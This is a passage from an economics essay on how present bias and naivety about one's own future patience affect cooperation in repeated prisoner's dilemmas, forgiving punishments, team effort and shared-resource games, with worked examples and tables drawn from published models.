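Under ordinary grim trigger, she could not renew the plan like this without violating external consistency, because the joint defection on the second day ends the agreement. The players can satisfy external consistency with a slightly modified trigger that treats only a lone defection as a breach. A joint defection then leaves the agreement intact, ready to start the next day, and her forecast for any given history never changes. The players defect in every round under either trigger. Her forecasts fail every day under the modified trigger, whereas under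 the ordinary one, on the second day she would stop expecting cooperation after one failed forecast.

This resembles the one-person procrastination that O'Donoghue and Rabin describe, in which someone always means to do a task soon and never does it, but naivety has a different effect here. A procrastinator puts off the task because she wrongly believes she will do it tomorrow. If she knew she wouldn't, she would often do it today, as the sophisticated student with the term paper does after a short delay. Two sophisticated players with β = 0.5, however, defect in every round, as the naive pair do. Present bias alone prevents cooperation here, and naivety adds only the false expectation that cooperation is about to begin. That expectation could still hurt a naive player if she had an outside option and stayed for the 3.25.

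Her forecast of future play is wrong only if β̂ is above 2/3. If β̂ = 0.6, she overestimates her future β by 0.1, but she expects the later losses to weigh only 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 in her future choices. That is less than 2, so she correctly predicts that both players will always defect. She also values the future correctly, at 1.75 including today, even though she is wrong about her own bias. If β̂ = 0.7, she expects the losses to weigh 2.1, so she predicts cooperation from tomorrow and values her plan at 3.25. Any higher β̂, up to 1, gives the same prediction and the same value.

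Naivety therefore matters only if the critical value lies between what a player is and what she thinks she will be, that is, if

β < (T − R)(1 − δ) / ((R − P)δ) ≤ β̂.

An analyst can't judge from β̂ − β alone whether this condition holds. If the gain from defecting were 1.53 rather than 2, the critical value would be 0.51. A player with β = 0.5 and β̂ = 0.52 would then make the same mistake as a fully naive one, expecting 3.25 and getting 1.75. As in Sarver's one-person problems, even a slight overestimate can matter.

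### Rising costs: naivety starts cooperation and then ends it

With constant payoffs, players with β = 0.5 defect from the start, whatever they believe. Their beliefs affect their actions once the amount they give up by cooperating changes over time. Suppose that a player gives up 0.5 by cooperating in round one and 2 in every later round. In round one, a lone defector then gets 3.5 instead of 5, and a lone cooperator gets 0.5 instead of −1. All other payoffs stay the same.

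The first case has two naive players with β = 0.5. Each expects both to cooperate from round two onwards unless someone defects now. Cooperating today is worth 3 + 0.75 × 3 = 5.25 to each player, and defecting is worth 3.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 4.25. Each player cooperates because she gives up 0.5 now for a future she expects to be worth an extra 1.5. In round two, she would have to give up 2 for the same extra 1.5, so both players defect and cooperation ends.

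Two sophisticated players reason backwards. They know they will both defect from round two onwards, whatever happens in round one. Each would lose 0.5 by cooperating now, without protecting any future cooperation, so they both defect immediately.

The table gives the results for both cost schedules. The values are those of each player in round one.

| Two players with β = 0.5 | β̂ below 2/3 | β̂ of 2/3 or more |
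|---|---|---|
| **Cost always 2** | | |
| Round one | Both defect | Both defect |
| Later rounds | Both defect | Both defect |
| Expected value | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| Actual value | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| **Cost 0.5, then 2** | | |
| Round one | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| Later rounds | Both defect | Both defect |
| Expected value | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| Actual value | 1.75 | 3.75 |

A threat to end cooperation deters a player only if she expects cooperation to continue otherwise. A player who overestimates her own future cooperation can therefore cooperate now, while the cost is low, and stop later, when it rises. In this example, a fully naive player will cooperate as long as the cost today is at most 1.5, but she expects her future selves to accept a cost of up to 3. If an agreement costs less than 1.5 at first and between 1.5 and 3 later, she will start cooperating and then stop when the cost passes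 1.5.

The false expectation can keep cooperation going for longer if the cost rises slowly. Suppose it is 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7 in the first five rounds and 2 after that. The naive pair cooperate for four rounds and defect in the fifth, when the cost first exceeds 1.5. The sophisticated pair foresee the breakdown in round five, so they have no future cooperation to protect in round four. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they never cooperate, much as cooperation unravels when players know which round is the last. Valued from round one, the naive players get about 4.93 each and the sophisticated players 1.75.

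The sophisticated player's immediate defection also depends on her partner. If she faced a machine programmed to play grim trigger, with costs of 0.5 and then 2, she would know that cooperating now would make it cooperate in round two. Cooperating now and defecting in round two would give her 3 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.45 × 1 = 4.95, compared with 4.25 for defecting at once. She would therefore cooperate in round one, like the naive player, but in order to exploit the machine in round two. She defects at once against another sophisticated player because he would not cooperate in round two, so she could not exploit him then.

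### Unfinished projects and shared resources

People who work alone can make the same mistake. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, study a two-stage project that brings no benefit until both stages are complete. They show that naive people may start a project and never finish it when the second stage takes more effort than the first. Fully sophisticated people always finish the projects they start.

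The running values β = 0.5 and δ = 0.6 produce this effect if the first stage costs 1, the second costs 5, and the finished project pays 10 a period from the next period on. A naive person values starting now at 2 and starting tomorrow at 1.5, so she starts. After that, she values finishing now at 2.5 and finishing tomorrow at 3, so she waits. She faces the same comparison every day, so she never finishes and gets nothing for the first stage.

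The error that harms a person working alone on this project can help two players who share it in the repeated game. The first stage of an abandoned project is wasted, but when two naive players cooperate in round one, each benefits from the other's cooperation. They get 3 each instead of 1, even though the later cooperation they were trying to protect never happens.

Haan and Hauck find something similar when two players draw on a shared stock of wealth over three periods. In their numerical example, with β = 0.5, naive players each take slightly less in the first period than sophisticated players (40.3% of the stock, compared with 41.1%) and end up slightly better off (a utility of 1.070, compared with 1.065). The sophisticated players know that both will overspend in the second period, so each takes more before the other can. In the one-person version, by contrast, the sophisticated player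 does better.

O'Donoghue and Rabin's analysis of projects also suggests why cooperation might become more demanding over time. They consider a person who must work 12 hours over two days and can work at most eight hours a day. Present bias makes her want to leave as much work as possible for the second day, which is also the schedule she is most likely to abandon. Two present-biased players who negotiated their own agreement would presumably want light obligations now and heavy ones later for the same reason. If they were naive, they would choose the kind of agreement they are most likely to break.

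### Evidence from experiments

Cooperation that starts and then breaks down is weak evidence of naive present bias unless the cost of cooperating has risen, because people also stop cooperating when costs stay the same. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, the experiment with robot opponents, the payoffs and the chance of another round never change during a game, so a subject who does best by cooperating in round one should keep cooperating. This is true even if she is naively present-biased, since she faces the same inequality in every round. Yet subjects commonly cooperated at first and defected later, and this pattern became more frequent with experience. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko interpret it as gambling on which round will be the last.

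Most laboratory games are also a poor test of β because subjects receive the money for all rounds at the end of the session. Kim (2017), in *Essays on Experimental and Behavioral Economics*, solved this problem by paying students for successive rounds a month apart. One group received the first-round payment on the day of the session. For another group, Kim delayed every payment by a month, so all the payoffs lay in the future and β did not affect how they compared. Over 20 repeated games, first-round cooperation was 71% with an immediate payment and 83% without one. In the last game, the rates were 68% and 90%.

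This is good evidence that an immediate payoff discourages cooperation, but it does not confirm the grim-trigger condition. Kim's payoffs were 5 for temptation, 4 for reward and 2 for punishment, so the right-hand side of the condition is 0.5. Multiplying the 75% chance of another round by the subjects' average monthly discount factor of 0.873 gives a δ of about 0.65. Cooperation then requires a β of only about 0.26, while the average β that Kim measured over a month was 1.007, with a standard deviation of 0.198. Hardly anyone can have had a β below 0.26, so the delay must have affected cooperation in some other way. It may have done so through uncertainty about the other player. The condition assumes that both players intend to play grim trigger, but a student paired with a stranger risks being the only one to cooperate, and that loss comes immediately.

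Kim's other experiment comes closer to testing self-prediction. Subjects recruited online played one round of a prisoner's dilemma each week. In the first week, they stated what they would do in the second week after each possible outcome. To test time consistency separately, Kim had them choose between a sooner and a later payment, then let them revise that choice three weeks later. Those who kept their original choice were less likely to depart from their plan for the game. Subjects with a higher β also cooperated more, although δ made no difference. Kim did not measure β̂, so the experiment cannot show whether those who broke their plans had expected to follow them. The more impatient and present-biased subjects were also more likely to drop out before the game ended.

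## Checking whether players can restore cooperation after a defection

Players who use grim trigger permanently stop cooperating after one defection, even an accidental one. People misread messages and miss payments, so partners who expect a long relationship may prefer an agreement that lets them resume cooperating. But resuming can require someone to make a sacrifice when the time comes. A naive player may wrongly expect that she will make it, even if she would never break the agreement on purpose.

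The examples below use a smaller temptation because players with β = 0.5 never cooperate under the earlier payoffs, so there would be no cooperation to restore. A lone defector now gets 3.5 and a lone cooperator 0. Mutual cooperation still pays 3 each and mutual defection 1, with δ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. The numbers follow from the definitions and do not come from a paper. Under grim trigger, a player would gain 0.5 by defecting but face later losses that she values at 1.5, so she keeps cooperating as long as no one has defected. The same is true for any β of at least 1/6.

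### A penance that is always due tomorrow

Suppose the players agree that if one player defects alone, she must then cooperate once while her partner defects. After this penance, both cooperate again. If she defects instead, she must still do the penance in the next round.

This agreement deters deliberate defection because a player who defects gains 0.5 today but gets 0 instead of 3 tomorrow, a loss she values at 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. But if A defects by accident, she can do her penance in the next round or put it off.

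| A's payoffs | This round | Next round | Every later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penance now | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Penance next round | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Doing the penance now costs her 1 and gets her 3 more in the next round, which is worth only 0.9 to her today, so she puts it off. If she is naive, she expects to value those 3 units at 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 tomorrow, so she is sure that she will do the penance then. The next day, she faces the same payoffs with β = 0.5 and puts it off again.

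B keeps defecting in the meantime, since cooperating with a defector would get him 0 instead of 1. One slip has led to permanent conflict, which A always expects to end in the next round. She values her plan at 2.35 but gets 1.75, the same as if the agreement had allowed no forgiveness. Her forecast satisfies external consistency without any special rule, because at every date she expects to do the penance the next time she owes it.

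A sophisticated player with the same β behaves differently. If she expected never to do the penance, she would do it now, because it lowers her current payoff by 1 and the later cooperation is worth 1.5 to her. If she expected to do it two rounds from now, she would still do it now, because waiting would lower her payoff by 2 in the next round and 3 in the one after. She values that loss today at 0.3 × 2 + 0.18 × 3 = 1.14, more than the 1 she would gain now by waiting. She waits only if she expects to do it in the next round. In the simplest equilibrium among her selves, every second self would do the penance, so she does it either immediately or one round later.

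Naivety therefore determines whether cooperation returns. In the earlier examples with constant payoffs, it changed what players expected but not what they did. A future self will do the penance without delay only if her β is at least 1/1.8, or about 0.56. As before, the size of a player's error matters less than whether it raises β̂ to this threshold. A partially naive player with β̂ of 0.56 or more puts off the penance forever, while one with β̂ = 0.55 acts like the sophisticated player.

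The first defection can also come from present bias rather than an accident. Persichina (2017), in *Cascading Defections from Cooperation Triggered by Present-Biased Behaviors in the Commons*, models a community that harvests a shared, regrowing resource. Its members are conditional cooperators, who cooperate as long as others do. They differ in how short-sighted they are and don't know one another's intentions. A naive member who means to cooperate can take more than she planned and set off a chain of defections, as others respond by harvesting more themselves. Persichina concludes that cooperation over a shared resource can decay without people increasingly intending to free-ride. The argument is theoretical, but it suggests that naive players may need to restore cooperation more often than other players do, while being worse at it.

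### One round of mutual defection

The players could instead agree that after a lone defection, both defect for one round and then both cooperate again. Neither sacrifices anything in the punishment round, because defecting is the best reply to a partner who defects. Only the return to cooperation could fail. By defecting at that point, a player would gain 0.5 but then get 1 instead of 3 for one round. She values that loss at 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is more than the gain, so she cooperates. If she is naive, she expects her future selves to value the loss at 1.2, so she correctly predicts that they will cooperate too.

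This punishment is easier to carry out than penance but deters less, since a defector would lose 0.6 instead of 0.9. If the temptation rose from 3.5 to 3.7, one round of mutual defection would no longer be enough to deter defection, but the players could make the punishment longer. With a temptation of 3.5, one round is enough for players with β = 0.5, but players with β = 0.3 need two rounds and players with β = 0.2 need four. If β is below 1/6, no number of rounds is enough.

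Mutual defection also hurts B, the injured partner, who gets 1 in the punishment round when he could have had 3. Both players would be better off skipping the punishment, and if they expect to skip it every time, the threat isn't credible. Penance avoids this problem because B gets 3.5 while A makes amends, so he has no reason to excuse her from it.

### What is known about forgiving strategies

Minwook Kang's *Forgiveness, cooperation, and present bias in the infinitely iterated Prisoner's dilemma* (*Theory and Decision*, November 2025) uses theory and simulations to study how present bias affects the propensity to forgive or punish. As mentioned earlier, Kang finds that the bias makes forgiving strategies harder to sustain in a Nash equilibrium but has no significant effect on punitive ones such as grim trigger. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another strategy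 while the others keep theirs. The forgiving strategies affected are tit-for-tat, with or without additional forgiveness, and win-stay, lose-shift.

A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies her partner's last move. A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats her last action after a high payoff (3 or 3.5 here) and changes it after a low one (0 or 1). Suppose both players use win-stay, lose-shift and A defects by accident. A gets 3.5 and defects again, while B gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so they return to cooperating after the single round of mutual defection described above.

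The example suggests why present bias weakens forgiving strategies more. Under tit-for-tat, a defector can return to cooperation after one bad round, so the loss that deters her falls in that round alone, and its weight can never exceed β. Grim trigger spreads the loss over every later round, and the total weight of those rounds grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so enough long-run patience can make up for any present bias. No δ can sustain cooperation under tit-for-tat if β is below 1/6, or under win-stay, lose-shift if β is below 1/4. With δ = 0.6, the lowest β that supports cooperation is about 0.17 for grim trigger, 0.28 for tit-for-tat and 0.42 for win-stay, lose-shift.

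A β of 0.5 was enough to break grim trigger in the earlier example with a temptation of 5, so Kang's result cannot mean that grim trigger is immune to present bias.

The study's abstract does not classify the players as naive or sophisticated. This may not matter much for the Nash condition, because naive and sophisticated players make the same choices as long as cooperation is safe and nobody defects. But a Nash equilibrium does not have to specify sensible behaviour in situations the players never expect to reach, such as recovering from a defection.

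Tit-for-tat can pass the Nash test and still fail to restore cooperation after a defection. With β = 0.5, it passes the test comfortably. But suppose both players use it and A defects by mistake. In the next round she is supposed to cooperate while B defects, and after that they take turns defecting. Following the strategy gives her 0, 3.5, 0, 3.5 and so on, which she values at 1.64 when that round arrives. If she defects instead, both players defect from then on, which she values at 1.75, so she defects. A naive player would not have predicted this, because she expects her future self to be patient and to value the alternation at 3.28 and permanent defection at 2.5. She therefore expects a mistake to lead to alternation, when it would actually lead to permanent defection.

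### Choosing a punishment that future selves will carry out

The Strotz–Pollak equilibrium that Chade and colleagues use is a better test for recovery, because it rules out profitable one-round deviations after any history, including one that begins with a mistake. The analyst has to apply it with the player's true β, because a naive player would apply β̂ to her future selves and approve a penance that none of them will carry out.

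Obara and Park apply the same kind of test to forgiving punishments, in which payoffs never fall as the punishment goes on. The simplest is a "stick-and-carrot" path, with one bad period (the stick) followed by constant better ones (the carrot). With β–δ weights, their two conditions come down to this: what a player gains by dodging the stick, and what she gains by defecting during the carrot, must each be no more than

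βδ × (carrot payoff − stick payoff).

Their games are symmetric and all players take the stick together, but the conditions for a lone offender have the same form. For the penance, the right-hand side is 0.3 × (3 − 0) = 0.9. Defecting during the carrot would gain A only 0.5, but avoiding the stick would gain her 1, which is more than 0.9, so the penance fails. She would carry it out only if later cooperation gave her at least 3.33 a round, and it gives her 3.

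Obara and Park find that under present bias, the harshest forgiving punishment has a relatively narrow gap between stick and carrot. A player tempted to defect today sees both as future payoffs, so β reduces them equally. Once the stick arrives, she feels it in full while β still reduces the carrot. Making the stick slightly milder therefore makes the punishment much easier to accept, and the players can then worsen the carrot enough to increase the overall threat. For β–δ discounting specifically, Obara and Park find that these forgiving punishments can be as harsh as any other symmetric equilibrium punishment.

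Making the penance milder also gets the offender in the example to do it. If she receives 0.2 in the penance round instead of 0, putting it off would gain her 0.8 but lose her 0.3 × 2.8 = 0.84, so she does it at once. The threat of this milder penance still outweighs the 0.5 that a deliberate defector would gain.

If the players cannot make the penance lighter, they can increase the loss from missing it. They might agree that an offender who misses her chance must wait through a round of mutual defection before she gets another. She then loses 1.14 by missing it, by the same calculation that persuaded the sophisticated player, and gains only 1. The sophisticated player expects this delay even without an agreement, because she knows which of her future selves will put the penance off. A naive player believes that any of hers would do it, so she needs the agreement to stop her from putting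 it off until the next round.

The players could also allow the offender only one chance and defect permanently if the offender misses it. The offender would lose 1.5 by missing it. Chade and colleagues also use the threat of permanent defection, to remove conflict between a player's selves, but here it means that a second accident, in the penance round, would end cooperation for good.

The table gives the lowest β at which each agreement works when δ = 0.6. The middle column assumes the players will carry out the response, and the last column tests whether a naive offender will do her part without delay.

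| Response to a lone defection | Lowest β that deters defection | Lowest β for carrying out the response |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent mutual defection | 0.17 | Any |
| One round of mutual defection | 0.42 | Any |
| Two rounds of mutual defection | 0.26 | Any |
| Penance, with a new chance every round | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Penance, with a new chance every second round | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Penance, with one chance only | 0.28 | 0.33 |

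An agreement works only if the players' β is above both figures in its row. Players with β = 0.5 can use any of these agreements except penance with a new chance every round. That agreement would probably appeal most to naive players, because it looks generous and would work if they were as patient as they expect to be.

An agreement that passes the check with a player's true β will also work if she is naive, as long as every way of breaking it brings an immediate gain and a later loss. Chade and colleagues call this the "punishment property". Raising β̂ above β only makes the later loss look larger, so a naive player who checks such an agreement will correctly predict that her future selves will keep it. Because players may not know their true β, and naive players overestimate it, they would do better to choose a response that still works if β is somewhat lower than they think, such as two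 rounds of mutual defection.

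## Comparing cooperation with what a player expects to achieve alone

In the examples so far, a player whose agreement collapsed got 1 a round from then on, whatever she believed about herself. In many partnerships, what she gets afterwards depends on how well she works alone, and a naive player overestimates how well she will. Her perceived outside option, meaning what she expects to get if the agreement ends, is therefore better than her real one.

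In *Teamwork as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Fahn and Hakenes (2019) study two present-biased people whose work takes effort now and brings benefits later. They can work alone or form a team that breaks up if either of them shirks. In most of the analysis, both are sophisticated and cooperate because they know how little they would do alone.

### Solo effort and preferred effort

Each person chooses an effort level e in every period. Effort costs her ce²/2 at once and brings an expected reward of eV one period later, where c and V are constants. Working alone, she maximises

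βδeV − ce²/2.

One more unit of effort adds βδV to the value of the reward and ce to the cost. She chooses the effort at which the two are equal, e = βδV/c.

When she plans for a later period, β cancels out, so she wants her future selves to choose e = δV/c. With β = 0.5, in every period she does half the work she wanted to do.

The round numbers below come from the definitions, not from the paper. If payoffs are scaled so that the reward for the preferred effort ("full effort") is worth 100 after discounting by δ alone, full effort costs 50. Half the effort brings half the reward but costs only a quarter as much.

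| β = 0.5 | Reward | Cost | Value seen in advance | Value on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Half effort | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |

In advance, full effort looks better than half effort by 12.5. On the day, β halves the reward but not the cost, so half effort looks better by 12.5.

### How the team holds together

In a team, the two people pool their work and split the reward equally. Teamwork doesn't make either of them more productive, so if both put in full effort, each gets what she would have got by working alone at full effort. Each can see how hard the other works, but no court could enforce a promise about effort.

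The split creates an extra temptation, because half the reward for a team member's effort goes to her partner. Her best way to shirk is to contribute nothing, work on her own project and still collect half of what her partner produces. With β = 0.5, this is worth 37.5 to her on the day (25 from her partner's work and 12.5 from her own), while keeping her promise is worth 0.

After that the team is finished, and both work alone. She loses 12.5 in every later round, and those rounds have a total weight of βδ/(1 − δ). She keeps her promise if

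12.5 × βδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 37.5,

which requires a δ of at least 0.857.

Fahn and Hakenes give the general condition in a 2017 working paper. With e for team effort and s for solo effort, it is

(βδeV/2 − ce²/2) − (βδsV − cs²/2) + [βδ/(1 − δ)] × [(δeV − ce²/2) − (δsV − cs²/2)] ≥ 0.

The first two brackets compare today's payoffs. Her partner's contribution does not appear because she receives her share of it either way. The rest is the value of staying in the team instead of working alone in every later round. If the team aims for full effort, V and c cancel out and the condition becomes

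βδ(1 − β)²/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − β + β².

With β = 1, the left-hand side is zero and the right-hand side is 1. Two people without present bias cannot sustain this team however patient they are, because each already works at full effort alone. Such a person would gain 50 today by shirking and lose nothing from the break-up. Present-biased people would lose something from the break-up, so for any β below 1, they can sustain full effort if δ is close enough to 1.

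A stronger bias can make cooperation easier because it makes working alone less productive, although it also reduces the weight of future losses. Full effort requires a δ of 0.963 at β = 0.8 but only 0.857 at β = 0.5. The required δ is lowest, at about 0.839, when β is near 0.36. At smaller values of β it rises again, because the lower weight on the future outweighs the lower productivity of working alone.

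This advantage can persist if teamwork also makes people more productive. Fahn and Hakenes consider a 5% gain when both partners contribute. With that gain, their formula gives a required δ of 0.902 for people without present bias and 0.815 for people with β = 0.5. A large enough gain would remove the difference, since everyone would then lose something by working alone.

The evidence that people use groups in this way is indirect. Fahn and Hakenes cite a study by Bauer, Chytilová and Morduch in South India, which found that among women who borrowed, those with present bias were particularly likely to use microcredit. The microcredit lenders require borrowers to join a group with joint liability and weekly meetings. The women may have wanted the discipline, but a preference for group loans does not show that they feared how they would behave without a group. In related theoretical work, *Hyperbolic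 Discounting and the Sustainability of Rotational Savings Arrangements*, Basu (2011) derives conditions under which present-biased members never defect from a savings group, even without contracts, social punishment or reputation.

### Whether she needs a partner

If the threat of working badly for ever can motivate her, she could presumably make that threat to herself. She would work at full effort until she lapsed, and after one lapse she would expect to work at half effort permanently. Economists call this a personal rule and analyse it as a repeated game between a person's selves at different times.

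In theory, the personal rule is easier to sustain than cooperation in a team. A lapse gains her only 12.5 today because she has no partner to exploit, while shirking in a team gains her 37.5. The later losses are the same in both cases. With β = 0.5, the rule therefore requires a δ of at least 0.667, while the team requires at least 0.857.

Fahn and Hakenes reply that she would not carry out the threat. After a lapse, she would do better to forgive herself and start again, and nobody could stop her. She could also postpone the rule before breaking it. With δ = 0.9, she values full effort from today at 225, but half effort today and full effort from tomorrow at 237.5, and she would face the same choice tomorrow.

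Two team members have the same reason to postpone, and each would agree if the other suggested it. They could treat any such suggestion as a breach, but they could also agree to drop that rule. Fahn and Hakenes therefore let players find new partners. Suppose every new team has to begin with a few rounds of solo work, and partners who postpone once split up in the next round. The number of solo rounds is set so that, at that point, each partner is indifferent between staying and leaving. Leaving means less work right away, which for a present-biased person makes up for the later delay in teamwork. But one round earlier, each partner sees the solo rounds only as a loss.

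In the example, if a new partner is always available, partners in a new team would work alone for three rounds and sometimes a fourth. Postponing gains 12.5 today, but the split that follows loses about 16.9 in today's terms, so neither partner suggests postponing. A person working alone has no new partner to move to, so they cannot use the threat of a split to keep themselves from postponing.

Their other argument is that a partner is less likely to accept a bad excuse, because people tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's. A lapse is also harder to ignore when it means breaking a promise to someone else. This seems right for co-authors and running partners, but the studies they cite are about how people explain sports results and car crashes, not whether people keep rules they have set themselves. Some people surely do keep such rules, and they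 need a team less.

### Naive players and the perceived outside option

A naive person works just as little alone as a sophisticated one with the same β, but she expects to do better in future. If she believes her future bias will be β̂, she expects to choose an effort of β̂δV/c, and she judges the break-up accordingly. For full team effort, the condition becomes

βδ(1 − β̂)²/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − β + β².

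Today's temptation and the weight she gives to later rounds still depend on her true β. Only her estimate of what she would lose in each of those rounds has changed. Fahn and Hakenes give the general constraint with β̂, and the short form above and the figures below follow from it. The last column applies the same change to the personal rule.

| β̂ (true β = 0.5) | Solo effort she expects | Loss per round she expects | Lowest δ for the team | Lowest δ for a personal rule |
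|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5 | 0.857 | 0.667 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 3.125 | 0.960 | 0.889 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.980 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | None | None |

Even modest optimism makes cooperation much harder to sustain. A person with β̂ = 0.75 expects her effort when working alone to fall short of full effort by half as much as it really would. Small shortfalls reduce her payoff very little, so halving the shortfall cuts the expected loss to a quarter. With δ = 0.9, the team fails once β̂ exceeds about 0.59. Aiming for less than full effort hardly helps, since a team with β̂ = 0.75 needs a δ of at least 0.958 to sustain any effort.

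The player must also expect her future selves to stay in the team, since otherwise there would be no future cooperation for her to protect today. If she is willing to cooperate now, she already meets this condition, because she imagines that her future selves will share her view of working alone and care more about the later rounds than she does now.

A fully naive person sees no reason to keep her promise. With δ = 0.9, she values a lasting team with another naive person at 225 and working alone at 237.5, because she thinks she will make only half an effort today and then work properly from tomorrow. Alone, she actually makes half an effort every day and gets 181.25. The team would have been better for her even by her own present-biased standards, but she turns it down because she mispredicts how she will work alone.

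The impossibility at β̂ = 1 assumes that both partners work equally hard. Fahn and Hakenes show that a person without present bias can belong to a team if her present-biased partner works harder than she does. The same adjustment can keep a naive person in the team. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, a sophisticated partner would have to work about 8% above full effort, and would still prefer this to working alone. The naive person stays if she trusts her partner to keep working this hard, because the team then gives her more than she thinks she could achieve alone.

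### A team in which naive players do better

*On the benefits of time-inconsistent preferences* (Weinschenk, 2021) reaches the opposite conclusion about naivety. It shows that present bias can benefit people who work together, and that they are better off naive than sophisticated. These results do not depend on contracts or punishments.

In this model, players work towards a shared prize, and their chance of winning it in any period rises with their total effort. Each is tempted to hold back and rely on the others' effort. A present-biased player is less willing to wait for the prize, so she works harder to get it soon, which counteracts the free-riding. Naive players misjudge each other's future bias as much as their own.

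A simplified version of Weinschenk's model suggests why naivety could help further. Two players with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 try to win a prize that immediately pays each of them 100. In each round, a player can add e to the probability of winning, at a cost of 200e², and they keep trying until they succeed.

| | Added by each player to the chance of winning |
|---|---|
| No present bias | 10.4 percentage points |
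| Sophisticated | 17.2 |
| Naive | 17.7 |
| Best for the pair in the long run | 18.7 |

Players without present bias do too little because each can wait for the other. Naive players expect to lose their present bias tomorrow and behave the same way, so they think having to try again in the next round would be worth only 64.9, when it would really be worth 69.6. Failure today therefore looks worse to them than it is, and they work harder to avoid it. Each ends up with a payoff worth 49.4 in the first round, compared with 49.0 for a sophisticated player.

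The naive players in both models expect to be patient, but patience is good for a person working alone and bad for a group in which everyone waits for someone else. Fahn and Hakenes's naive worker therefore thinks too well of what will happen if she shirks, while the naive prize-seeker thinks too badly of it. The models also differ in what a player gains by acting now. The worker pays today for a reward that arrives later, so present bias makes her lazy. The prize-seeker can win today, so it makes her hurry. (Gans and Landry's *Procrastination in Teams* also finds that naivety can be a desirable trait in a teammate.)

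Pessimism about the future can also help sophisticated players. *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project under Time Inconsistency* (Altınok and Yılmaz, 2017) studies people who pay towards a joint project over several periods. Sophisticated present-biased contributors know that their future selves will want to put off paying, so they pay more at the start. In one example, four contributors with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.8 can finish a project in two periods. Contributors with a constant discount factor of about 0.74, which puts the same total weight on the future, need five.

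### Optimism about life after a break-up

A player compares what she expects if she cooperates with what she expects if she does not. Optimism about future cooperation makes her more willing to cooperate now, as in the earlier example with rising costs, but optimism about how she will do alone after cooperation ends makes her less willing. To find out whether naivety makes her more or less willing overall, an analyst has to calculate both expectations using β̂.

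The same change applies to the grim-trigger condition. The punishment payoff P should be what the player expects to get after a break-up, which may differ from what she would actually get. In the prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 3.5, a reward of 3, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.6, defecting gains her 0.5 today. The later rounds have a total weight of 0.75, so she cooperates only if she expects defection to lose her at least 0.67 in each of them. If she correctly expects 1 a round after a break-up, a loss of 2, she cooperates. If she expects to get more than 2.33 a round on her own, she defects, although she will then get only 1.

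## Adding each player's beliefs about the other

In the prisoner's dilemmas so far, each player has believed that her partner was like her. A naive player therefore wrongly expected both herself and her partner to be patient. If a player's beliefs about herself and her partner can differ, she may be right about both, naive about both, naive only about herself, or naive only about her partner.

People may usually be naive only about themselves. Haan and Hauck cite Daniel Kahneman for the view that people see other people's biases more clearly than their own. Fedyk found the same pattern when students predicted how they and their classmates would handle a deadline.

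In the earlier game with rising costs, cooperation starts only if each player is naive about both herself and her partner. A player with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.6 gives up 0.5 by cooperating in round one and 2 in every later round. Two players who are naive in both ways cooperate in round one because each expects cooperation to last. If each is naive only about herself, she still expects to be willing to cooperate in round two, but she knows that her partner will defect then. The agreement will end whatever she does, so she has no future cooperation to protect and defects in round one. A player who is naive only about her partner also defects in round one, because she knows that she will break the agreement herself.

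If A makes both errors and B makes neither, A cooperates in round one while B defects. A's payoffs are then worth 1.25 to her, less than the 1.75 she would have got by defecting too, and B's are worth 4.25 to him. So the benefit of naivety in that game depends on having a naive partner.

### Drawing on a shared stock

Haan and Hauck's common-pool game leaves out threats and punishments, which makes the effect of beliefs easier to see. Two players share a stock of 1. In periods 1 and 2, each takes as much as she likes, and in period 3 they split the rest equally. Consuming c gives utility c^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1, so the players benefit from spreading their consumption over time. In the game, δ = 1, and the numerical example uses β = 1/2 and ρ = 1/3, so utility is the cube root of consumption.

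In period 2, a player who takes one more unit loses only half a unit in period 3, because her partner would have got the other half. Even a patient player is therefore tempted to take too much. With ρ = 1/3, a player's best choice is to take (2/β)^1.5 times what she will get in period 3. That is about 2.8 times for a patient player (β = 1) and 8 times for a player with β = 0.5.

Two patient players would therefore each take 37% of the stock left in period 2, and two biased players 44% each. If a patient player faced a biased one, the patient player would take only 22% and the biased one 62%, leaving 8% each for period 3.

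In period 1, players can only guess which of these will happen. Let W be the stock that a player expects to be left after period 1, and let x and y be the fractions of it that she expects to get in periods 2 and 3. She then takes

a₁ = W / [β(∛x + ∛y)]^1.5.

The less she expects to get from the remaining stock, the more she takes now. The cases differ as follows.

- Players without present bias expect to take 37% each in period 2. They take 29.8% each in period 1.
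- Players who are naive about both make the same forecast, but their bias today leads them to take 40.3%.
- Players who are right about both know that each will take 44% in period 2, which leaves little for period 3. Saving is worth less to them, so they take 41.1%.
- A player who is naive only about herself expects to be the patient one facing a greedy partner. She thinks she will get only 30% of the remaining stock over the last two periods, when she will really get half. She takes 47.8%.

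The player who is naive only about herself expects her partner to take 34.5% in period 1. She assumes that he shares her view of the future, in which he gets most of what is left and so has good reason to leave plenty. But he expects her to get most of what is left, so he takes 47.8%, as she does. Together they use up 96% of the stock in the first period. Haan and Hauck prove that first-period consumption follows this order for any β below 1.

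The first four rows of the table are theirs. They do not work out the last row's case for this game, in which players are naive only about their partners, but it follows from the same formulas.

| Each player's beliefs | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Utility in period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 0.298 | 0.149 | 0.053 | Not comparable |
| Right about both | 0.411 | 0.079 | 0.010 | 1.065 |
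| Naive about both | 0.403 | 0.086 | 0.011 | 1.070 |
| Naive only about herself | 0.478 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.984 |
| Naive only about her partner | 0.345 | 0.138 | 0.017 | 1.089 |

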